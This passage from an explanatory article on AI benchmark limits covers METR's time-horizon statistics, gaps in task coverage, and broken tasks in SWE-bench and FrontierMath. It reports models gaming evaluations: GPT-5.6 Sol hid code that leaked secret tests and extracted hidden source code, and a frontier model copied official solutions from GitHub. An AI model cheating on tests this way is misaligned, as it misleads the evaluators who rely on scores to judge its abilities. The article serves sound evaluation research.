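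For closed models, evaluators can adapt the prompt instead. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) optimised the prompt separately for each model and found that this changed the rankings significantly. It didn't repeat the optimisation to see how much the results vary, and it included no recent reasoning models. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) suggests that repeats matter, because the best-scoring prompt often changes with the evaluation conditions, especially in small tests.

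*No Second Run* (2026) runs each version of a model under every available evaluation setup and keeps the highest score on each benchmark. This avoids penalising a model for one unsuitable format, but the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If five setups suit a model equally well and chance moves each score by about 2 points, the best of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. The error mostly cancels out when the models being compared are run under the same number of setups, but not when one is run under five and the other under only one.

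## METR's time horizon: too few long tasks

The evaluation organisation METR reports a model's ability as a length of time instead of a percentage. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. By the spring of 2026, the best models could do so many of METR's tasks that too few hard ones remained to estimate their horizons precisely. Because the test lacked harder tasks, a larger token budget or a better prompt would not have solved this problem.

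### From passes and fails to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on its tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate.

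Each model then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, within limits on tokens and time. METR fits a curve to the passes and fails. The curve gives the probability that the model completes a task with human time t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50 percent, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80 percent and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

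h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the second factor is 0.099 and the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. If β is 1 instead, the 80% horizon is 3 hours. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 were close to an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6. The model had about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a day and a half of work, but reached 80% only on tasks of about an hour.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. METR compares its human times to what a new hire or freelancer would need, since someone who already knows the project would be faster.

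### What the suite contains

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. There are 66 very short tasks, 157 from the HCAST collection, and 5 from RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering. The shortest take a person about a second. Only 31 take eight hours or more, only five of those take 16 or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours.

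METR expanded the suite because the previous version had just 14 tasks of eight hours or more. With the additional tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon changed little, from 289 to 320 minutes, but the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Other models' horizons changed more, with GPT-5's rising by 55 percent and those of two versions of GPT-4 falling by 35 and 57 percent. Since 2023, the longest horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

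The harness seems to matter much less. METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes with one and 270 with the other, a small difference next to an interval that runs from under two hours to about 21 hours. However, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the older software. METR staff also report finding no significant difference when they tried Claude Code and Codex instead of METR's scaffolds.

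### Why near-perfect results say little

A task is most informative about h when the model passes it about half the time. If the slope is known, the information that one attempt gives about log h is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50 percent, 0.06 at 94 percent and 0.02 at 98 percent. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, reports that Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 98 percent on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes and 94 percent on those between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. By this formula, the 82 shortest tasks together give about as much information as six tasks that the model passes half the time.

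The horizon estimate therefore depends mostly on the few long tasks. Suppose a suite has five tasks of 20 hours each, a model attempts each once, and β is 1. If the model's horizon is 40 hours, it has a 67 percent chance of passing each task and a 33 percent chance of passing exactly four. If its horizon is 200 hours, those chances are 91 percent and 31 percent. Exactly four passes are about equally likely in both cases, although one horizon is five times the other.

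Somewhat shorter tasks would help to distinguish the two horizons. Of 26 tasks that take 10 hours, the model would pass about 21 with the shorter horizon and 25 with the longer one. But METR's tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, and one family that happens to suit the model could easily produce a difference of four. If a model passed every attempt at every task, it would have no finite horizon, because a larger h would always fit the results slightly better.

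More attempts at the existing tasks can't replace new tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. If the outcome of an attempt depended only on the task's human time and chance, all of a model's attempts at a given task would have the same outcome in about 60 percent of cases. The observed figure was 83 percent. A model usually succeeds on every attempt at a task or fails on every attempt, so an eighth attempt adds little information to the first seven.

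### Opus 4.6 under other assumptions

METR first put Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours, as Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* reported. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty that made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, and Opus 4.6's to 12 hours. METR then tested how far other reasonable choices would move the result:

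| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count all tasks under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Use only the private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only the private tasks and adjust for errors | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, Opus 4.6 does better but gets a shorter horizon. This happens because the model sometimes fails trivial tasks. With a 9-hour horizon and the slope of about 0.95 that fits the improved results, the curve predicts a failure rate of about 0.3 percent on a one-minute task. Opus 4.6 actually fails about 2 percent of the time on the shortest tasks. Fitting those failures requires a shallower curve, which also falls more slowly on long tasks and so crosses 50 percent at 12 hours instead of 9.

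Results from enough long tasks would correct the curve. But at eight hours, the two curves predict success rates of 56 and 53 percent, and 31 tasks are too few to detect that difference. Short tasks provide little direct evidence about a strong model's horizon, but they can still shift the estimate by hours by changing the curve's slope. The change substantially affected only Opus 4.6, which at the time had the longest horizon of the models METR had measured.

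The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out the five RE-Bench tasks, which are among the 34 tasks METR has published. Opus 4.5 had passed four of these five in 0 to 50 percent of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 passed them in 86 to 100 percent. METR thinks the scores are genuine and not a result of the model having seen the tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them, simple checks by METR found no sign of memorisation, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that involve improving the performance of a program or training method. METR therefore thinks the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

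METR also tried other shapes for the curve, which changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. One alternative uses the same slope for all models, so a few failures by Opus 4.6 on easy tasks no longer change the slope of its curve. Based on METR's figures, this method gives a horizon of a little over 8 hours. It predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than any other method METR tried, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it predicts better than separate slopes. Its better predictions are a good reason to prefer 8 hours to 12 as a single estimate, although both are within METR's confidence interval.

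The LessWrong critique argues that with intervals this wide, the test can't distinguish between models that obviously differ in ability. METR staff replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which all the models share. If the suite contains unusually easy long tasks, every model's horizon will be too high, but the comparison between them may still be right. This reply is fair for models in the middle of the range but weaker for those at the top, because leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent but changed most other models' by only 5 to 10 percent.

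### How long the long tasks really take

METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Where it had both estimates and measured times, it compared them and found that 80 percent of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. For a single timed attempt, the factor was about three.

Errors of this size tend to lengthen the horizons of the best models, because the tasks listed as longest are more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated. If a task listed at 20 hours really takes 12, a model that completes it gets credit for a 20-hour task. METR estimated the effect by adding artificial errors to the human times, recording how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to no error. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.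 In a simpler test, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, and the horizons of recent models fell by only 10 to 15 percent.

METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which causes an error in the opposite direction. If three people finish a task in five hours each and a fourth gives up after ten, the task probably takes a typical person longer than five hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Some failures may have had nothing to do with difficulty, in which case the adjustment is too large. Both corrections are uncertain and they are similar in size, so it is hard to say whether the published horizons are too long or too short overall.

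The trend is more stable than the individual horizons. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, because an error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor. The doubling time would change more if the error grew with task length. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, who would finish them faster than a typical professional and so make the tasks look too short.

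### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and gave its horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The phrase "at least" suggests a censored score, which is a result known only to be at or above some value. But the interval starts well below 16 hours, so even the 16-hour minimum isn't certain. The interval also includes Opus 4.6's 12 hours, so the two horizons alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview is the better model.

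A month later, METR (2026) got three very different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same scaffold, and the result depends on how those attempts count:

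| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks.

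In the invented suite with five 20-hour tasks, the scoring of two attempts can change the horizon sixfold. Suppose a model solves two tasks without cheating, cheats on two and fails one. With β at 1, the horizon that matches a pass rate of p is 20 × p/(1 − p) hours. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gives a p of 2/5 and a horizon of 13 hours. Counting them as successes gives a p of 4/5 and a horizon of 80 hours. Excluding them gives a p of 2/3 and a horizon of 40 hours.

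None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out biases the sample of remaining tasks if the model cheats mostly on those it finds hard. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. METR adds that the evaluation's prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the harness can affect this result.

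A shortage of hard tasks shows up differently in time horizons than in percentage scores. On ARC-AGI-3, the top six models all had near-perfect scores, so the test clearly no longer separated them. A time horizon has no maximum, so models that are too capable for METR's suite still get different and sometimes very large numbers. The warning signs are wide intervals and results that change with the analysis. A percentage score at its ceiling can hide part of a model's lead, but a time horizon can also be far too long, as GPT-5.6 Sol's 270 hours probably is.

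### Making longer tasks

The LessWrong critique asks why METR hasn't simply paid for longer tasks. METR staff answered that money isn't the only obstacle. They had already spent several researcher-years on the incomplete set of human times for HCAST and RE-Bench. A task that takes a month also needs people who are willing and able to spend a month on it. Joining short tasks together doesn't help, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

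Long tasks are also less realistic when self-contained, since most human work of that length involves other people and knowledge of the project. METR suggested in one reply that the time horizon may at some point not be worth maintaining in its original form. METR might then be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether a model's horizon is over 200 hours.

MirrorCode avoids part of the problem by using existing software. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced the benchmark in April as a project that METR had funded and developed with Epoch AI. The model gets a program's documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. Epoch AI checks that the output matches exactly, including on tests the model hasn't seen. The benchmark has 25 target programs, and its leaderboard uses the 15 medium and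 large ones, each rebuilt in two programming languages. Evaluators can make the test harder by choosing larger programs, and they don't need a person to solve a task first to know the right answer.

In one MirrorCode task, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI reports that this took 14 hours and cost $251, and that a human engineer without AI would need an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, even the lower figure is 80 hours, well beyond METR's longest task. But nobody has timed a person on this task. In Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski, who led the engineering, calls a similar estimate for another program of about that size "extremely speculative". MirrorCode can therefore show that models complete very large tasks of this kind, but it can't place them accurately on METR's scale.

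Before even this benchmark was finished, models had solved many of the early tasks that Adamczewski's team created. The larger programs kept the benchmark useful when the full version came out in July. Opus 4.7 led with 56 percent, and no model could rebuild the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent.

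Some of that success may come from memory, because the target programs are open source and models have probably seen the code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs with no such signs and failed on others that had them, so memory can't be the whole explanation. A bigger limitation is that the original program fully specifies what the new one should do. Few month-long projects are specified so precisely, and METR staff considered MirrorCode less representative than they had hoped.

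METR's curve may also not keep its shape for longer tasks. The formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A similar flat stretch beyond 30 hours would make horizons rise sharply even if models improved little, and a steep stretch would make real progress look slow.

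They suggest avoiding this problem by plotting the models' estimated ability directly, without converting it into hours. The result looks almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. This avoids the question of what a 200-hour horizon means, but estimating ability still requires tasks hard enough to separate the best models.

METR released a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026, adding tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that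 the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is longer than any task in the old suite, so the one-week figure depends on the new tasks and on how well METR has estimated their human times.

Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that require judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful.

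## Missing subjects and faulty questions

METR's suite had too few long tasks, but a test can also leave out a whole skill or subject. A model that is better at that skill then scores no higher for it. Some of the questions in a test may be faulty, so correct answers fail or wrong ones pass. OpenAI judged about 30 percent of the tasks in one popular coding benchmark to be broken, yet a model has scored 80 percent on it.

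### How easily a sample misses a skill

Suppose a skill makes up a share p of the task space, and a benchmark has n tasks drawn from it at random. The chance that no task needs the skill is

(1 − p)^n.

If 1 percent of the tasks in a task space need a certain skill, a random test of 100 tasks has a 37 percent chance of including none of them. Two models that differ only in that skill would then get the same score. In another 37 percent of samples, exactly one task needs the skill. That task is worth one percentage point, while chance moves a score near 50 percent on a 100-task test by about five points. Evaluators would need about 300 tasks to bring the risk of missing the skill below 5 percent. If the task space consisted of 100 skills of this size, a random test of 100 tasks would miss 37 of them on average.

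Real benchmarks can do worse than a random sample of tasks, because developers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and that a program can grade. A skill such as calming an angry client may have no chance of being included, and then adding more tasks chosen the same way doesn't help.

Tasks also come in clusters. SWE-bench takes all its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Suppose a benchmark takes 100 tasks from ten projects, and only one project in a hundred needs a certain skill. The chance that the benchmark misses the skill is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent, because the developers made only ten independent choices.

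### Benchmarks compared with real jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks, to the US labour market. It draws two lists from O\*NET, a government database that describes 1,016 occupations and the activities each involves. One list has 23 job families, such as legal work or management, and the other has 41 skills, such as getting information.

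GPT-5 then matched each of 10,288 sampled tasks to every job family and skill it involved. Two people reviewed 90 tasks to check the matches, and agreement was about 91 percent for job families and 89 percent for skills.

Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of 23 job families (56.5 percent) and 35 of 41 skills (85.4 percent). One matching task appears to be enough for a family to count as covered, so coverage of even those 13 may be very thin. A larger benchmark doesn't necessarily cover more families. WebShop has 12,251 tasks and covers two families, while GDPval has 220 tasks, written by professionals from their own fields, and covers 11.

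Most of the tasks fall under computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6 percent of US workers. Other fields get little attention even though people do much of the work on computers:

| Job family | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

A random sample of 100 examples from this collection has a 74 percent chance of containing no legal work. The benchmarks mostly test getting information and working with computers, and they hardly test dealing with other people, which most jobs require.

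Coverage by difficulty is also uneven. Wang and colleagues measured a task's complexity by the number of separate steps an agent took on it. Outside computing, business and office work, few tasks had more than six steps, so almost none would show whether a model could handle a long legal or medical project.

It is less clear how much of this is a fault. A coding benchmark does not need to cover legal work if its users make claims only about coding, and good programmers can build software for other fields. The study also leaves out ordinary question-and-answer tests such as LawBench, so it understates how much models are tested on legal knowledge. Its figures matter most when someone cites high scores on coding benchmarks as evidence that a model can do office work in general.

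### When one subject dominates

A subject can be in a benchmark and still have very little effect on the overall score. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a measure called Harmony, which is high when a benchmark's subjects are similar in size and a model does about equally well on all of them.

To compute it, they split a benchmark into k groups of related questions. Group i contains a share w_i of the questions, and the model's accuracy on it is a_i. Its overall accuracy is μ. Each group first gets a closeness score,

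K_i = exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²),

which is 1 if the model does as well on the group as on the whole test and falls towards zero as the two move apart. The number b sets how fast it falls. It depends on the spread of the accuracies and is never below 0.02. The groups' sizes and closeness scores are then combined into shares that add up to one,

p_i = w_i K_i / (w_1 K_1 + … + w_k K_k),

and Harmony is the entropy of these shares divided by its maximum:

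H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_k log p_k) / log k.

It runs from 0, when one group has the entire weight, to 1, when all the shares are equal.

An invented science test shows what can go wrong when Harmony is low:

| Subject | Share of questions | Specialist model | Generalist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| Physics | 15% | 50% | 75% |
| Chemistry | 15% | 50% | 75% |
| Score on the test | | 78% | 75% |
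| Score with equal weights | | 63% | 75% |

The specialist scores 3 points higher than the generalist on the test, but would score 12 points lower if each subject counted equally. Harmony is 0.75 for the generalist, because biology has too many questions, and almost zero for the specialist, whose accuracy is also uneven across subjects.

Biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, while physics, chemistry, geography and environmental science count for much less. A model that improved only in chemistry would barely raise its score.

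Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models. They grouped questions by the probabilities a model assigns to the words of the answer, rather than by subject label. They then removed between 5 and 50 percent of each benchmark's questions, choosing ones that closely resembled others and removing more where Harmony was low. Scores on the high-Harmony benchmarks stayed about the same, while scores on the low-Harmony ones changed by statistically significant amounts. The original low-Harmony scores had therefore depended partly on how many near-duplicates the benchmark contained.

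Harmony has two weaknesses as a measure of coverage. It can't detect a subject with no questions, so a science test without any chemistry could still get a perfect 1. It also depends on how evenly the model performs across subjects, so a model that really is bad at physics lowers the Harmony of a perfectly balanced test. The results by model size show this effect. Harmony fell as models got larger in the Qwen and Llama families but rose in the Gemma and OLMo families. A table of accuracy by subject is easier to interpret, but someone has to label the questions first.

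### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark with good coverage loses some of it if its questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to solve this problem. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500. Each task gives a model a bug report and the project's code. The model's fix must then pass hidden tests written for the project developers' fix.

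In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out why, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of writing the fix. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
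- In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other problems.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 difficult tasks, so it comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the 500 in the benchmark. If no model could pass those 82, the best honest score would be 83.6 percent. The leading model, at 80.9 percent, would then have had only about 13 more tasks to gain, which could explain why progress had slowed.

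But a model can pass some of these tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82, a model could reach 89.8 percent without solving any of the other 51. In one case, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly call for. GPT-5.2 had evidently learned in training that a later version of the software introduced a parameter of that name. In its reasoning, it recalled this and guessed that the hidden tests would check for the new behaviour.

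OpenAI then looked for memorised solutions more widely. It used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have leaked them in its questions, but a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

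Luck is the other way past a faulty test. A test that insists on one function name rejects most correct fixes but accepts the ones that happen to use that name. Let e be the share of tasks whose tests wrongly reject correct solutions, and let a be the average chance that a correct solution to such a task passes anyway. A model that solves every task correctly can expect a score of

1 − e(1 − a).

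If e is 16.4 percent and a is zero, this gives the 83.6 percent above. If a is 25 percent, meaning a quarter of correct solutions pass, it gives 87.7 percent. A model can also raise a without memorising answers, by learning to write code the way a project's developers do.

### SWE-bench Pro: a score above the apparent limit

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and teams of five engineers judged 249 of them broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the public tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

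When they repaired the benchmark, Dan and colleagues changed or removed many more tasks. All three counts would imply a limit below the score that models had already reached:

| Who counted | Tasks with faults | Best possible score if nobody could pass them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AI agents | 200 (27.4%) | 72.6% |
| OpenAI's engineers | 249 (34.1%) | 65.9% |
| Dan and colleagues | 480 (65.7%) | 34.3% |

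A score of 80.3 percent means the model solved about 587 tasks and left 144 unsolved. Even if OpenAI's agents had judged all 144 of those broken, the model must have passed at least 56 other tasks that they judged broken. Using the judgments of OpenAI's engineers instead, the minimum is 105.

Some faults make a task easier. OpenAI found tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Its engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks in the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1 percent. Leaving these tasks out of the count raises the apparent limit only to about 75 or 77 percent, which is still too low, so the model must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or misleading descriptions.

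Copying is one way to do that. During their repair work, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the official solution from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of these. The other 114 make up 16 percent of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. It is unknown whether copying contributed to the 80.3 percent.

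The count of 480 is so much higher partly because it includes every task whose own files Dan and colleagues changed, even if the fault only occasionally affected a grade. In 247 of these tasks, the problem was in the grading software or the environment. Another 141 had tests that required something the instructions never stated, and in 15 the instructions contradicted the tests. All these faults can make a correct solution fail. In 56 other tasks, the faults made passing easier, because the instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests checked too little. The remaining 21 had various smaller problems.

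Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the repairs. They corrected instructions but didn't rewrite tests to match, and they dropped tasks whose tests were wrong. To check a corrected instruction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task from the new text alone.

One repaired task was to write a program that lists the applications on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the hidden test requires "Sample", but the agents reported "Sample.app", which was a reasonable reading of the instructions. No agent passed before the repair, but all five systems did once the instructions said to remove ".app". Dan and colleagues examined 27 repaired instructions, 18 of which belonged to tasks that every system had failed.

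On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4 percent and failed only four. This shows that most of the top models' earlier failures had little to do with ability. It doesn't show how many points the repairs added, because Dan and colleagues also dropped 89 tasks and blocked internet access. The new instructions may also make some tasks easier than intended, and the models could still have memorised public solutions in training.

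### FrontierMath before and after its correction

Mathematics problems seem less prone to such faults because each has one definite answer. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the 350 problems in FrontierMath, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in the research-level Tier 4.

Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, long underestimated the number of errors in the benchmark. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* said that Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems and assumed 10 percent to be safe. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update of 12 June addressed errors in 42 percent. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

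The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists some earlier errors in grading and question wording. The grading code for one Tier 4 problem was faulty, and five model configurations turned out to have answered it correctly. One of the public problems was worded incorrectly, so several models solved it correctly as written but gave an answer that didn't match the one on file.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version and that their ranking stayed similar. Both results would be expected if the errors mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong and affected all models alike. Such errors still shrink the measured gaps between models. If every answer is marked wrong on 42 percent of the problems, and those problems are otherwise typical, a true lead of 20 points is measured as about 12.

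Only a system tested on both versions can show the size of the effect. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, collects Tier 4 scores for two such systems, partly from a secondary leaderboard. One is GPT-5.5. The other is Google's AI co-mathematician, a system that directs AI agents on mathematical research. The first column after the names leaves out two public problems:

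| System | Old Tier 4 | Corrected Tier 4 | Expected from the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% (17 of 48) | 72.5% | about 59% |
| AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 of 48) | 75.6% | about 79% |

The last column is a rough estimate. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, so about 29 of the 48 were sound. If all 17 problems that GPT-5.5 solved were sound, it solved 59 percent of the sound problems, and it should do about as well on the corrected ones.

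Digital Applied attributes the near-doubling of GPT-5.5's score mostly to the corrections, but they probably explain only part of it. With 41 problems in the new set, 72.5 percent is about 30 correct answers, 12 or 13 more than before. For the corrections to account for the whole gain, GPT-5.5 would have had to solve practically all 12 corrected problems and still solve every problem it had solved before. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives the new score as about 75 percent, which is even harder to explain by the corrections alone.

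The rest may be due to chance, since each score is uncertain by about 7 points, or to different settings in the two runs. A larger token budget is a less likely explanation, because Epoch AI describes the same 1-million-token limit for both versions.

The co-mathematician's rise is more consistent with the corrections. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) says that Epoch AI entered the problems itself, without the developers seeing them. But according to Digital Applied, the system's first run didn't have the computing limits that applied to other models, so the old score isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's.

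### Why an error rate is not a ceiling

GPT-5.5's old score also shows that faulty questions can substantially lower the score of a model that is well below the highest possible score. If no faulty problem could be passed, the highest possible score on the old Tier 4 was about 60 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 25 points below that, and the errors still reduced its score by a large part.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a similar result after removing flawed questions from several physics benchmarks and correcting their grading. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent and Claude Fable 5's from 47.0 to 75.7. The models were nearly tied before the audit and Sol led by three points after it, but that lead could easily be chance, because the percentages fit a set of only 116 questions. Sol leads by 91 to 84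 percent, or nine questions, when a question counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeded.

On three other physics benchmarks, the auditors blamed the benchmark or the grader in 148 of 152 cases and the model in the other four. The models had apparently failed all these cases. An audit of failures finds the errors that lower a score but misses those that raise it, such as a wrong answer that matches a wrong answer key. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had the same bias, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed. The corrected scores may therefore be somewhat too high.

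A benchmark's error rate doesn't show how many faulty tasks reject correct solutions and how many accept wrong ones. On a benchmark where 30 percent of the tasks are faulty, a model that solves everything correctly would score 70 percent if the faulty tests reject every correct solution, 85 percent if they reject half, and 100 percent if they are only too lenient. Even in the first case, a model that has memorised the expected answers can pass the faulty tasks and score above 70 percent. To calculate the highest possible score, an evaluator needs to know how often each faulty task rejects correct solutions and whether the models could have seen the answer it expects.

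## How to detect a ceiling

Two models with the same score may be equally capable, or the test may have failed to separate them. An evaluator can tell from the scores whether chance could hide a difference between the models and whether the tasks were too easy or too hard for them. To find out whether the harness limited a model's performance, the evaluator has to change part of the setup and run the models again.

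### What the scores alone reveal

Suppose a model can solve a share p of the task space, and a test draws n tasks from it at random. The measured score typically misses p by about one standard error, which is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 50 percent on 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 7 points, so a model that is truly 5 points better will tie or lose about a quarter of the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point gap requires about 1,570 tasks. About 620 are enough if both models attempt the same tasks and get different results on a fifth of them, because tasks that both pass or both fail add no noise to the comparison.

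Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use this kind of comparison to measure saturation. If the top models tie but still have room to improve, they call the benchmark stagnated, not saturated. Their saturation index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is close to 1 when the top five models' scores differ by no more than noise, and close to 0 when they are far apart. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the paper's threshold for high saturation.

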